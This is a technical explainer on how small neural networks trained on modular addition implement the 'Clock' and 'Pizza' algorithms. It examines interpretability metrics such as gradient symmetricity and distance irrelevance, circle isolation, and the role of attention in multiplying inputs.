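A V x_a + (1 − A) V x_b = ½ V(x_a + x_b) + (A − ½) V(x_a − x_b).

The first term is the midpoint that the Pizza algorithm uses. Only the second term contains products of the inputs, because A depends on both inputs. An ordinary transformer therefore gets both an additive signal and a multiplied one, and would score 0 only if the later layers did not use the additive signal or the heads cancelled it out.

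Research on other trained networks supports this explanation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe trainable attention as a weak nonlinearity. They found that some MLP neurons receive both the sum of a cosine in a and a cosine in b, and a wave in a + b at the same frequency, but that attention is too weak to give every neuron the wave in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025), report that transformers with constant attention and with trainable attention both have additive "Pizza" neurons in the first layer and "Clock" interactions later on. None of this work breaks down Model B's 33%, so each part's contribution is still unknown.

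Using the full gradient may also affect the score. The definition includes all 128 dimensions, even directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, whereas the plots use only six principal components. Sensitivity in the low-variance directions has little to do with how the network handles its circles, but it can still raise or lower the score. Comparing the score before and after projecting onto the six components would show whether this matters.

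### When the design of the network decides the score

Before computing the score, it is worth checking whether the network could have scored anything else.

| Network | What the hidden neurons receive | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP that adds the embeddings | The sum of the embeddings | Exactly 1 |
| One-layer transformer, constant attention, answer read at an equals sign | The sum and a fixed vector | Exactly 1 |
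| One-layer transformer, constant attention, answer read at b | The sum and a separate copy of b's vector | Close to 1 if the copy has little influence |
| MLP that applies a ReLU layer to each embedding before adding | The sum of two separately transformed embeddings | Not fixed |
| MLP that concatenates the embeddings | Each embedding through its own weights | Not fixed |
| Transformer with trainable attention | A weighted sum whose weights depend on both inputs | Not fixed |

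The equals sign matters because the skip connection at its position carries the equals sign's own vector instead of b's. The two-layer network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* belongs in the first row, since its neurons receive only the sum of the two input vectors. An MLP with a separate embedding matrix for each input also scores exactly 1 if it adds the two embeddings.

So for Model A, a score near 1 mostly confirms what its constant attention already implies. The score doesn't show what the MLP then does with the sum.

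This guarantee weakens with depth, even if attention stays constant. In a two-layer transformer, the first MLP processes the positions of a and b separately, and each position has its own skip connection. The second attention layer then adds vectors that have already passed through a nonlinearity. The final logits no longer have to depend only on the sum of the embeddings, so a score of 1 would reflect what the network learned.

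The score is most useful for networks with trainable attention, which can produce either result. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times that of Model B. After several attempts, they got a network with a circular embedding matrix and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This network could have multiplied its inputs but hardly did. Its correct logits also had the Pizza pattern, so Zhong and colleagues classified it as a Pizza.

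### What high and low scores rule out

A score close to 1 is strong evidence against the ideal Clock, whose similarities range from −1 to 1. But it isn't enough to establish the Pizza, because Zhong and colleagues list non-circular networks as having symmetric gradients too. This is one reason to check the embedding matrix first.

Even with clean circles, a network could do something other than take absolute values after adding. Let x and y again be the coordinates of the midpoint, and suppose that a network squared them instead:

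x² − y² = cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) cos(w_k(a+b))

2xy = cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) sin(w_k(a+b))

These equations double the angle exactly, without the small error of the absolute value version. The network would find the right answer using multiplication, but its logits would contain the square of the Pizza factor. The network would score exactly 1 because it still uses only the sum. Telling squaring from taking absolute values therefore requires looking at the logits or the MLP weights, since the score is the same for both.

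A low gradient symmetricity score does not show that a network uses attention to multiply the inputs, as Zhong and colleagues' Clock does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found low scores in MLPs that concatenate the embeddings and have no attention layer. They argue that the score mainly reflects whether the neurons' cosines in a and in b have the same phase.

This can happen, for example, if a network with concatenated inputs turns the circle for b by a quarter turn and then follows the Pizza algorithm. Every sum comes out a quarter turn too far round the circle, which the output weights can correct. The gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are at right angles for every triple, so the network scores 0, like the ideal Clock, even though it takes midpoints and absolute values.

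The networks in the fourth row of the table also show why a low score is ambiguous. Zhong and colleagues found that these networks closely resembled MLPs that add the embeddings directly and have two hidden layers, and that both were more Pizza-like than an adding MLP with one hidden layer. Yet the fourth-row networks' gradients with respect to a and b need not match, because the two inputs can activate different neurons in the first ReLU layer. We would have to measure the score to know how much the gradients differ.

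### Looking behind the average

The score is an average, so very different networks can have the same score. A score of 33% could come from a network with one Pizza circle and two Clock circles, or from one with three circles that each mix addition with multiplication. It could also come from a concatenating network that turns one input by about 70.5 degrees, whose cosine is 0.33.

In their 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues classified networks above 98% on this measure as Pizza and the rest as Clock. This is a sensible way to pick out networks that are almost purely additive, but it groups a network at 90% with one at 5%. A network with two Pizza circles and one Clock circle of equal strength would score 67% and also be classified as Clock.

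We learn more by computing the similarity separately for each circle and plotting it against a − b. To do this, we project both gradients onto the plane of one frequency, using the vectors C_k and S_k from the Fourier transform, and then take their cosine similarity. An ideal Clock circle gives a cosine wave that falls from 1 at a = b to nearly −1 for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. A Pizza circle gives a flat line at 1, and the Pizza with the quarter turn gives a flat line at 0. If a circle mixes addition and multiplication, we expect a curve between the wave and the line at 1.

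## Testing how the correct logit varies with the difference between the inputs

Gradient symmetricity indicates whether a network adds its embeddings, but not what it does with the sum, which the logits can help show. The Pizza's ideal logit is the Clock's multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, so a Pizza network should produce smaller correct logits for inputs that lie far apart on its circles. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in a table of logits, then summarized the table in a score called distance irrelevance.

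### The table of correct logits

To build the table, we run the network on all 3,481 input pairs (a, b) for p = 59 and record only the correct logit, the score for c = a + b mod p. We put each logit in row a − b and column a + b, both modulo p, so the pair (8, 6) goes in row 2, column 14. Every pair gets its own cell because, at an odd modulus, the sum and difference together determine both inputs. This fails at an even modulus. Modulo 12, for example, (1, 1) and (7, 7) both go in row 0, column 2, and no pair goes in row 0, column 3.

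Keeping only the correct logits singles out the factor we want to see. When c = a + b, the term cos(w_k(a+b−c)) equals 1 at every frequency, which leaves

correct logit (Clock) = Σ_k A_k

correct logit (Pizza) = Σ_k A_k |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|

where A_k is the strength of circle k. An ideal Clock therefore has the same number in every cell. In an ideal Pizza, the number is constant along each row but changes from row to row. With Model A's three main frequencies at equal strength, the first three rows would contain 3.00, 2.30 and 1.21.

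Zhong and colleagues found that the correct logits within a row are roughly equal in Model A but not in Model B.

The rows of a Pizza table can look like irregular stripes, since neighbouring values of a − b may be far apart on a circle. For a single circle with frequency k, sorting the rows by k(a−b) mod p makes the pattern easier to see. The logits should then start high, fall to nearly zero in the middle of the table and rise again.

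### Distance irrelevance

The score compares the variation inside the rows with the variation in the whole table:

distance irrelevance = [(1/p) Σ_d std(correct logits with a − b = d)] / std(all p² correct logits)

Here std is the standard deviation. We compute it separately for each of the p rows, average the results, and divide by the standard deviation of all the cells together. The score lies between 0 and 1.

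For example, if p = 3 and the rows of the table are (9, 10, 11), (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 6), the standard deviation is 0.82 within each row and 2.49 across all nine numbers. The score is 0.82/2.49 = 0.33, so most of the variation lies between the rows.

Model A scores 0.17 and Model B scores 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock. In their plots, however, they counted a network as Pizza if it scored below 0.6, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses the same cutoff, so a network that scores 0.5 could get either label.

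The score uses standard deviations, so it makes the dependence on a − b look smaller than a share of variance would. If all rows are equally spread out, the square of the score is the share of variance inside the rows. On that assumption, a − b accounts for 97% of the variance in the correct logits of Model A, which scores 0.17, and 28% for Model B, which scores 0.85. (If the rows are unequally spread out, these percentages are upper limits.) A network in which a − b accounts for half the variance would score about 0.71, well inside the Clock range.

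### What the ideal algorithms score

An ideal Pizza network scores exactly 0 because its correct logit depends only on a − b. Every row therefore has a standard deviation of 0, while the table as a whole still varies.

A Pizza with approximate angle doubling has a higher distance irrelevance. In the eight-neuron version, the correct logit also depends on a + b and ranges from 77% to 100% of its ideal value, which gives a distance irrelevance of 0.17 with one circle. The match with Model A is probably a coincidence, because trained networks use more neurons and several circles. Still, a network can score 0.17 without multiplying its inputs.

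The score is undefined for an ideal Clock, because all the correct logits are equal, so both standard deviations are 0 and the ratio is 0/0. A trained Clock has a score only because its correct logits are not exactly equal, and the score describes this remaining variation. If the variation were random noise unrelated to a − b, the score would be about 0.99 at p = 59, slightly below 1 because the row averages differ a little by chance. If the variation depended only on a + b, every row would contain the same 59 values and the score would be exactly 1.

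Chance affects the score more at smaller moduli. At p = 31, pure noise scores about 0.976. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses this modulus, and the grokked networks in its main comparison all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so their correct logits depend on a − b no more than noise would. These networks concatenate their inputs, and Zhong and colleagues also found very high scores in concatenating networks. Such a score is good evidence against the Pizza pattern, but it doesn't show that a network multiplies its inputs as the Clock does.

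Model B's 0.85 is clearly below the noise level, so either the average or the spread of its correct logits must change somewhat with a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summed the activity of all hidden neurons with the same frequency in the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong's group had published. In both networks, the total was largest when the inputs were close together on the circle and fell as they moved apart. They conclude from this that the logits of both networks must depend on a − b. That is probably right for the Clock network, but the total is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is, because the output weights can add and subtract neurons in ways that partly cancel it.

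### A ratio without a size

Dividing by the total variation removes all information about its size. Suppose a Clock's correct logits are all close to 20, with a variation of 0.05 that depends only on a − b. Its distance irrelevance would be near 0, as for a Pizza, although the variation makes no practical difference to the network.

The opposite error can happen when a Pizza compensates for the input differences where its correct logit is small. Suppose one Pizza circle has factor f, and a second has an accompanying pizza at half strength, which changes the factor to f + ½ − f². Without noise, both score 0, since both factors depend only on a − b. With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the correct logits, the first circle scores about 0.3 and the second about 0.75, because the second circle's logits vary less with a − b and noise makes up more of their total variation. The second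 circle then looks like a Clock, although it uses midpoints and absolute values just like the first.

The mean and standard deviation of the correct logits are therefore worth reporting next to the score. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also record how much the ratio varies from row to row, which would reveal a network whose logits vary little for most differences but a lot for a few.

### Why the output pattern defines the Pizza

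Distance irrelevance depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that produce the same logits get the same score even if they compute them in different ways. Zhong and colleagues accept this because of their lemma that the Pizza factor appears in any symmetric sum of two points on a circle.

Let x = w_k a and y = w_k b be the angles of the inputs. A neuron that treats both inputs alike receives α(cos x + cos y) + β(sin x + sin y), where α and β are its weights. The rules for adding cosines and sines turn this into

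cos((x−y)/2) · [2α cos((x+y)/2) + 2β sin((x+y)/2)].

Training can change α and β, but these appear only in the bracket. The factor in front is the same for every neuron on that circle. Its absolute value factors out of the ReLU, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the factor is negative, the bracket changes sign. Different networks can therefore combine their neurons differently and still have |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| in their logits.

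The last step is exact only for neurons that add no constant to their input, and trained neurons do add one. In the 44 neurons that Zhong and colleagues analysed for one circle, the constants lie between 0.085 and 0.273, while the input weights of most neurons have a length between 1.1 and 1.6. When a and b are almost opposite, the sum of their embeddings is so short that the constants keep most of these neurons switched on. A ReLU that stays on is linear and takes no absolute values, so we expect the logits to fall off somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

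Zhong's group also notes that a function can be symmetric as a whole without being symmetric in every region. For example, |x| + |y| is symmetric, but where x is positive and y is negative it equals x − y, which is not symmetric. The lemma covers only symmetric sums, so it makes the factor likely but doesn't guarantee it. The better evidence is that the pattern appears in trained networks.

The table can also separate some circuits with the same score. A network that squares the midpoint's coordinates has the factor cos²(w_k(a−b)/2), so it scores 0 like the Pizza. But for inputs a third of a circle apart, its correct logit has a quarter of its full strength, while the Pizza's has half. Near opposite inputs, the Pizza's curve comes to a sharp point, while the squared curve flattens out. A network that uses the absolute value of the midpoint's dot product with the line for c has the same ideal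 correct logits as the Pizza. The two differ only in the logits for wrong answers, which this table leaves out.

### Circle isolation

The full table mixes all of a network's circles. To examine one circle at a time, Zhong and colleagues used circle isolation, keeping only the first two principal components of the embedding matrix, or the third and fourth, and so on. They left all the other weights unchanged and ran the network again on every pair of inputs.

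With one circle, Model A's accuracy is 32.8%, far above the 1.7% expected from guessing, so the circle helps the model predict the correct answer. With three circles, Model A reaches at least 91.4% and Model B reaches 100%.

Model B's isolated logits unexpectedly varied with a + b. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network still adds the angles almost perfectly, so all pairs with the same sum reach the same point, and that the damage affects only the final read-out.

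Deleting the other circles to isolate one could itself make the correct logit depend on a + b. Neurons that responded to the deleted circles now receive a constant input and give a constant output, which adds an amount to the logit of each candidate c that depends only on c. The correct candidate is a + b, so in the table this amount varies with a + b. That dependence raises distance irrelevance towards 1, so a high score for an isolated circle may partly come from the deletion.

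It is better to keep one frequency at a time, using the vectors C_k and S_k from the Fourier transform, because principal components can blend circles of similar size. *Grokking Can Be Steered* kept the constant part of the input weights whenever it removed frequencies, which avoids shifting every neuron's starting point. Accuracy also needs a baseline, such as the accuracy from keeping the same number of random frequencies. In the paper's standard networks at p = 31, the six strongest frequencies preserved 86% accuracy, while six random ones preserved 40%.

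Circle isolation also works when the two inputs have separate embeddings. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer of this kind that used the Pizza algorithm, but its two sets of circles were slightly misaligned. On one circle, the points for a = 6 and b = 3 nearly coincided, so the logits were largest around a − b = 3 instead of 0. This moved the pattern down the table without changing its shape. Such a shift doesn't affect distance irrelevance, because the score doesn't depend on which rows have the largest logits.

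### How well each formula fits

With one circle left, we can compare the logits directly with the two formulas, using all 59³ logits and not just the correct ones. Zhong and colleagues scaled the logits and each formula to mean 0 and variance 1 and measured how much of the variance the formula explains:

| Model A's circle | Frequency k | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
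| Second | 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| Third | 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The three accompanying circles fit their own formula, −cos(w_k(a−b)) cos(w_k(a+b−c)), nearly as well, at 97.2% to 97.7%.

An explained variance of 75% may sound like partial support for the Clock, but the two formulas are so similar that a perfect Pizza would also give the Clock formula a high value. The squared correlation between them is the square of the average factor divided by the average squared factor:

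(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same figure from fitting each formula to artificial logits made from the other. The 99.2% is therefore the useful number in the table. A network that squared the midpoint's coordinates would give about 96% for the Pizza formula and 67% for the Clock formula, so Model A is closer to a network that takes their absolute values. Its Clock figure is a little below 81%, which fits with logits that fall off slightly faster than the ideal factor.

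A better comparison is to fit the Clock formula first and then check how much the Pizza formula adds. The same researchers did this for all their grokked networks. Adding the Pizza terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and 0.001 for noise. This rules out the Pizza pattern, even though the Clock terms explained only 57% of the variance in the standard networks and 42% in a variant that spread the computation over more neurons. The remaining variance differed between random seeds, so the researchers found little evidence of a second shared algorithm, but the fit doesn't identify what the remainder is.

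The result also depends on which logits we fit. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the part of the logits that passes through the absolute values resembles a Pizza, but the full logits resemble a Clock because doubled frequencies fill in the weak rows. A network can therefore be a Pizza on each circle and still look like a Clock as a whole. Isolating the circles of Model A also removed the accompanying circles, which is one reason its Pizza pattern was so clear.

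### When the two scores disagree

Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity usually agree. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1. For example, the very wide transformer with ordinary attention that they classified as a Pizza had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995.

For conflicts, they give each score a different job. Low distance irrelevance decides in favour of the Pizza, because a dependence on a − b is highly suggestive of it. High gradient symmetricity rules out the Clock, because multiplying the inputs makes the gradients differ. The rule has these consequences for networks with circular embeddings:

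| Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity | Reading under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Pizza |
| High | Low | Clock |
| Low | Low | Pizza |
| High | High | Not a Clock, and no evidence of a Pizza |

The third row gives the right answer for a concatenating network that rotates one circle by a quarter turn and then follows the Pizza steps. The network's gradients are at right angles, as an ideal Clock's are on average, but its correct logit still depends only on a − b, so its distance irrelevance is 0.

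The last row is harder to interpret. A constant-attention network that reads its answer at an equals sign has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so it cannot be a Clock. If its doubled frequencies make the correct logit vary little enough with the difference between the inputs, as they largely do in the network of Yip and colleagues, noise could move its distance irrelevance into the Clock range. The rule would then leave it without a label, although its neurons take absolute values of a sum. To classify such a network, we have to fit the absolute value part separately or examine the MLP weights.

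### Testing one frequency at a time

The rule can also mislabel a hybrid network, which has both Clock and Pizza circles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that hybrids exist, since their networks changed gradually from one type to the other as the attention rate varied. This evidence is indirect, because mixing both methods within every circle would also produce a gradual change.

A hybrid with two ideal Clock circles and one ideal Pizza circle, all equally strong, has a correct logit of 2 + |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. The Clock circles add the same number to every cell, so all the variation comes from the Pizza circle and the distance irrelevance is 0. Gradient symmetricity would be about 23%. It would be 33% if the gradients were equally long, but the Pizza circle's gradients are usually shorter than the Clock circles'. The rule for conflicts would classify the network as a Pizza, although two thirds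 of its correct logit at a = b comes from Clock circles.

Circle isolation solves this problem by giving each circle its own table. We can also separate the frequencies without editing the network, by using the fact that each one contributes its own cosine to the logits. For each difference d and frequency k, compute

B_k(d) = (2/p²) Σ Q_abc cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where the sum runs over all pairs with a − b = d and all candidates c. B_k(d) is the strength of the frequency-k cosine in the logits at that difference. Cosines at other frequencies average out to zero, so a Clock circle at frequency 3 does not affect the result for frequency 17. Plotted against distance on the circle, the ideal cases look quite different:

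| How the network uses the circle | B_k at a = b | Inputs a third of a circle apart | Inputs opposite each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared midpoint | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pizza with accompanying pizza at half strength | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The repaired Pizza is the easiest to confuse with a Clock, but its curve, unlike a Clock's, has a hump between its two ends. This test cannot separate an accompanying pizza from its main circle, because k is the frequency of the output. The accompanying pizza has twice that frequency in the embedding matrix, but both contribute to the same output cosine and so appear together in B_k. Isolating each of them in the embedding matrix shows what it contributes.

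A network's label can also change during training. Zhong and colleagues isolated pairs of principal components at several stages of training in a transformer with ordinary attention, and found a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early and gradually faded. A network stopped early may therefore have a much lower distance irrelevance than it would after full training, even if it already gets every sum right.

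## What attention patterns and attention strength show

In a one-layer transformer, only attention can directly multiply a number computed from input a by a vector computed from input b. The ReLU neurons after it apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. Researchers can therefore look for a Clock by inspecting the attention weights, or by weakening attention and checking whether the Clock disappears. Both methods give useful evidence, but even in the network where Nanda and colleagues first described the Clock, attention does only part of the Clock's multiplication.

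### How a head multiplies two inputs

Recall that a head with weight A on a, weight 1 − A on b and combined matrix V outputs the midpoint ½V(x_a + x_b) plus the term (A − ½)V(x_a − x_b), and that only this extra term contains products. Write u for w_k a and v for w_k b, and let the weight follow a cosine wave in each input:

A = ½ + γ(cos u − cos v)

The number γ sets how strongly the weight swings. If V passes on the circle of the same frequency, the extra term is γ times

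(cos u − cos v) · (cos u − cos v, sin u − sin v) = 2 sin²((u−v)/2) · (1 − cos(u+v), −sin(u+v)).

The right-hand side contains the cosine and sine of u + v, which the Clock needs, and the head produces them before any ReLU. It also contains a part that depends only on a − b, which other heads or the MLP have to cancel.

On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but these products distinguish the two pairs. They are (3, 1.73) for 1 + 7 and (1, 1.73) for 2 + 8.

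The factor sin²((u−v)/2) is 1 when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle and 0 when they are equal. Position vectors aside, equal inputs have the same vector, and any weighted average of two identical vectors is that same vector. A head therefore can't help double the angle for 1 + 1, and the MLP has to do it. The weaker the Pizza's midpoint is, the more attention helps. If the MLP squared the midpoint, its factor would be cos²((u−v)/2). With suitable output weights, the two factors would then add up to 1 for every pair, giving a perfect Clock with half of its multiplication done by the MLP.

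### The network trained modulo 113

In January 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported evidence that trained heads behave this way. They trained their main network on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and read the answer at an equals sign. Each head gave the equals sign only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention, so its weights on a and b added up to almost exactly 1. Removing this attention to the equals sign made no difference.

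The equals sign is the same for every sum, so each head effectively has a lookup table with one score per number. To get the weight on a, the head subtracts b's score from a's and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A single cosine wave explains 92% to 99% of the variance in each head's table, so a plot of the weight for all pairs of inputs shows a repeating pattern.

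The differences between entries run from about −5 to 5, so the weight on a ranges from under 1% to over 99%. Even over this range, a straight line explains 97.5% of the variance of the sigmoid's output. Replacing the sigmoid with that line slightly reduced the test loss (error on unseen sums). The weight then has the form of A above, with a shift in the waves that can differ between heads.

The four heads do different jobs:

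| Head | Frequency of its attention weights | Frequencies it passes on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | Almost only 35 | Products at frequency 35 |
| 2 | 52 | Almost only 52 | Products at frequency 52 |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | All five key frequencies | The plain sum of the embeddings |

Heads 1 and 3 have nearly opposite attention patterns: when head 1 gives weight A to a, head 3 gives it about 1 − A. Both heads apply nearly the same linear map V to the embeddings, so their outputs add up to approximately V(x_a + x_b), which is what a head with constant attention produces. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the pair amplifies the embeddings, and they speculate that weight decay favours this because the amplification keeps the embedding matrix small.

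The network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention supplies products at 35 and 52, while at 14, 41 and 42 the MLP receives little more than the sum of the embeddings, as in a Pizza network. Heads 1 and 3 show that a periodic attention pattern does not prove multiplication. Each looks like a multiplying head, but the variation cancels when we add their outputs.

### What the other evidence from 2023 adds

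Nanda and colleagues also examined the matrix that connects the 512 hidden neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank is about 10, so the neurons influence the logits almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The part of the matrix outside these directions is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same score.

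This shows that the network computes its answer from five circles, but it does not distinguish Clock from Pizza, because a Pizza network reads out its answer through the same cosines and sines. A pure wave in a + b explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined output along each direction. An ideal Pizza network would reach only 81%, because its wave is multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. The fit is about as good at frequencies 41 and 42, where attention supplies no products, as at 35 and 52, so the MLP must be removing most of the Pizza factor at 41 and 42 by itself.

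That is possible without any multiplying heads, as the doubled frequencies in the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues show.

Individual neurons don't distinguish Clock from Pizza decisively either. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variance explained by a formula that combines cosines and sines of a and b at one frequency with products of them. But such a formula also explains 96% of the variance of a neuron that applies a ReLU to the plain sum cos u + cos v, with no constant added, because the ReLU creates the products.

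The ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network, have the same limitation. Reducing the neurons' output to waves in a + b cut the loss by 77%, but this would probably help a Pizza network too, since it would replace the varying factor with its average of 0.64. In the ideal version of Model A, the right answer's lead for inputs 26 apart would rise from 0.07 to about 0.67. Deleting all four attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, but a Pizza network would also fail, because without attention the equals sign receives no information about a and b.

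We learn more by fixing every attention weight at ½, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and checking how well each frequency still works. In the network trained modulo 113, performance should drop most for frequencies 35 and 52.

### Multiplying and routing in newer networks

A more recent experiment found the products before the MLP's nonlinearity, so an earlier stage must have computed them. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which generates an image by removing noise from a random one. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum.

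In the simplest setting, with one picture per number, both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply were concentrated on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the input to the MLP's nonlinearity, products of the two had largely replaced the waves in a alone or b alone. Along directions that Kim and colleagues estimated for each answer, these products matched the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, explaining 87% to 96% of the variance. A head in this model can also put weight on the position where the answer appears, so its weights on a and b need not sum to 1. The argument about equal inputs therefore does not apply, and attention can do more of the multiplying.

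Attention can also depend strongly on the input without doing any arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that adds numbers written either directly or as variables. The second layer's attention picks out the right tokens, and the addition happens afterwards, through the matrices that carry the selected information and the MLP. When the input is more complicated than two numbers, attention weights may vary only because the network has to find the numbers to add.

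### Turning attention up and down

Inspecting the weights of one network shows what its heads do. To find out how the strength of attention affects the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate α, which replaces each attention weight with α times the trained weight plus 1 − α. The head's output then becomes

(1 − α/2) V(x_a + x_b) + α(A − ½) V(x_a − x_b).

The term that contains the products grows in proportion to α, while the plain sum falls to half its strength as α goes from 0 to 1. The network can use products at any α above 0, but when α is small it needs larger weights for them to have much effect, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

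The researchers ran three sets of experiments, drawing α at random between 0 and 1 in each. The first kept the width, the number of dimensions in the embeddings, at 128, the second varied it from 32 to 512, and the third used two to four layers at width 128. The researchers classified the networks by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, then used logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, to draw the boundary.

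One-layer networks with circular embeddings were mostly Pizzas at low attention rates and mostly Clocks at high ones. When width also varied, the boundary between the two was an almost straight line that rose with width, so wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. The transition also appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function, when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign.

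The paper's introduction calls the transitions between Clock and Pizza sharp, but its argument for hybrid networks depends on the change being continuous. The formula for the head's output also gives no reason to expect a jump. The filter for circular embeddings excludes about two thirds of the one-layer networks, including some with low attention rates, so the sweep does not show that every network with weak attention is a Pizza.

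Zhong and colleagues attribute the effect of width to the linear layers gaining capacity with every added dimension while each attention weight remains a single number. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it, because going from width 32 to 512 also increases each head from 8 to 128 dimensions and the MLP from 128 to 2,048 neurons. Any of these changes could move the boundary.

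Yip and colleagues reverse the scale, so a rate of 1 in their paper is the Pizza end. McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues keep the 2023 convention. The definition of constant attention also varies. The 2023 study fixes every attention weight at 1, while Yip and colleagues fix every weight at ½. Later weights in the network can compensate for this difference.

The networks in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* divide attention equally among a, b and the equals sign. With this fixed attention and layer normalization, which rescales activations, all of them reached 100% test accuracy modulo 113 at some point in training, without the usual long delay between fitting the training pairs and getting unseen pairs right. The task therefore doesn't require trained attention. The paper describes the Pizza as relying on piecewise memorization, which is hard to reconcile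 with this result, because equal attention is the design most closely associated with the Pizza and these networks generalized without the delay.

### Pizza with ordinary attention

If the boundary keeps rising with width, it should eventually pass α = 1, and even a network with ordinary attention should then become a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues tested this extrapolation at a width of 1,024, twice the largest in their sweep. After several attempts, they obtained the network described earlier, which is a Pizza on both scores. This one success doesn't establish how common such networks are, but it shows that a network with trainable attention isn't necessarily a Clock.

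A network of this kind can avoid multiplying if its attention weights stay close to ½ for all inputs, or if they vary in ways that cancel across heads, as in heads 1 and 3 of the network trained modulo 113. To cover both cases, we can compute (A − ½)V(x_a − x_b) for each head, add the results, and compare the total with the plain sum at each frequency. If the total is small at every frequency, attention contributes little multiplication, even if the individual patterns vary a lot.

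### Changes during training

The balance between adding and multiplying can shift during training. Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in a run with ordinary attention, probably because a head with small random weights gives a and b almost equal scores, so its attention weights start near ½. The sum of the embeddings is available from the first step, but the products become strong only after the head learns to vary its attention weights.

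This process continues after the network reaches perfect accuracy. Nanda and colleagues divide the training of their main network into memorization, up to about pass 1,400, circuit formation, up to about 9,400, and cleanup, up to about 14,000. The network learns its general method well before its accuracy on unseen sums rises. That rise comes suddenly during cleanup, while weight decay is still removing what the network had memorized. A Clock or Pizza label should therefore come from measurements taken after the weights have settled, ideally repeated at a later checkpoint.

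### Networks without attention

Removing attention does not always produce a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues trained several MLPs with 256-dimensional embeddings and hidden layers, and the results depended heavily on how the networks combined their inputs. Networks that concatenated the embeddings generally had very high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, although they had no attention head to perform multiplication. When the researchers isolated the circles of one such network, the logits resembled those of an isolated Clock but did not match them. The researchers left the explanation to later work.

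The neurons' phases offer one. A neuron that receives a cosine in a with phase φL and a cosine in b with phase φR has the input

cos(u + φL) + cos(v + φR) = 2 cos((u + v + φL + φR)/2) · cos((u − v + φL − φR)/2).

If the network adds embeddings from a shared matrix, φL equals φR in every neuron. All neurons on a circle then share the factor cos((u−v)/2) and respond weakly to the same input pairs. If the network concatenates the embeddings, φL − φR can vary between neurons, so different neurons respond weakly to different pairs. When these differences are evenly spread, the factor's average absolute value is 2/π, about 0.64, for every pair. The correct logit then no longer depends on a − b, although each neuron still applies a ReLU to a sum.

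Zhong and colleagues also trained a network that added its inputs but had a separate embedding matrix for each. This network could put the two circles in different planes, letting each neuron choose its phases independently, as in a concatenating network. But it scored roughly the same as the network with a shared matrix. The contrast between adding and concatenating therefore seems to depend on which solutions training tends to find as well as on what the design allows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found the same contrast, with adding and concatenating networks near opposite ends of both scores.

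### Attention as a weak nonlinearity

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that attention supplies fewer products than the Clock description suggests. They call attention a weak nonlinearity because only some first-layer neurons carry a second-order term, the wave in a + b.

In their plots, the total activity of neurons with the same frequency is strongest near the line a = b. When attention is trainable, the plots also show faint patches away from that line. They trace these patches to a few neurons with the second-order term. The formula for a single head predicts patches there, since its products are strongest when the inputs are far apart on the circle.

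They also examined a Clock network that Zhong's group had published, applying principal component analysis to the inputs of all the neurons with frequency 21. Two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc almost identical to that of a Pizza network. The disc alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a weighted average of two points on a circle always lies on the straight line between them, so a single head produces points inside the disc whatever its weights are. The close match with the Pizza network is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the points lie near the midpoints of those lines. But this is one frequency in one network, and a frequency such as 14 in the network trained modulo 113 should look the same even though other frequencies there have multiplying heads.

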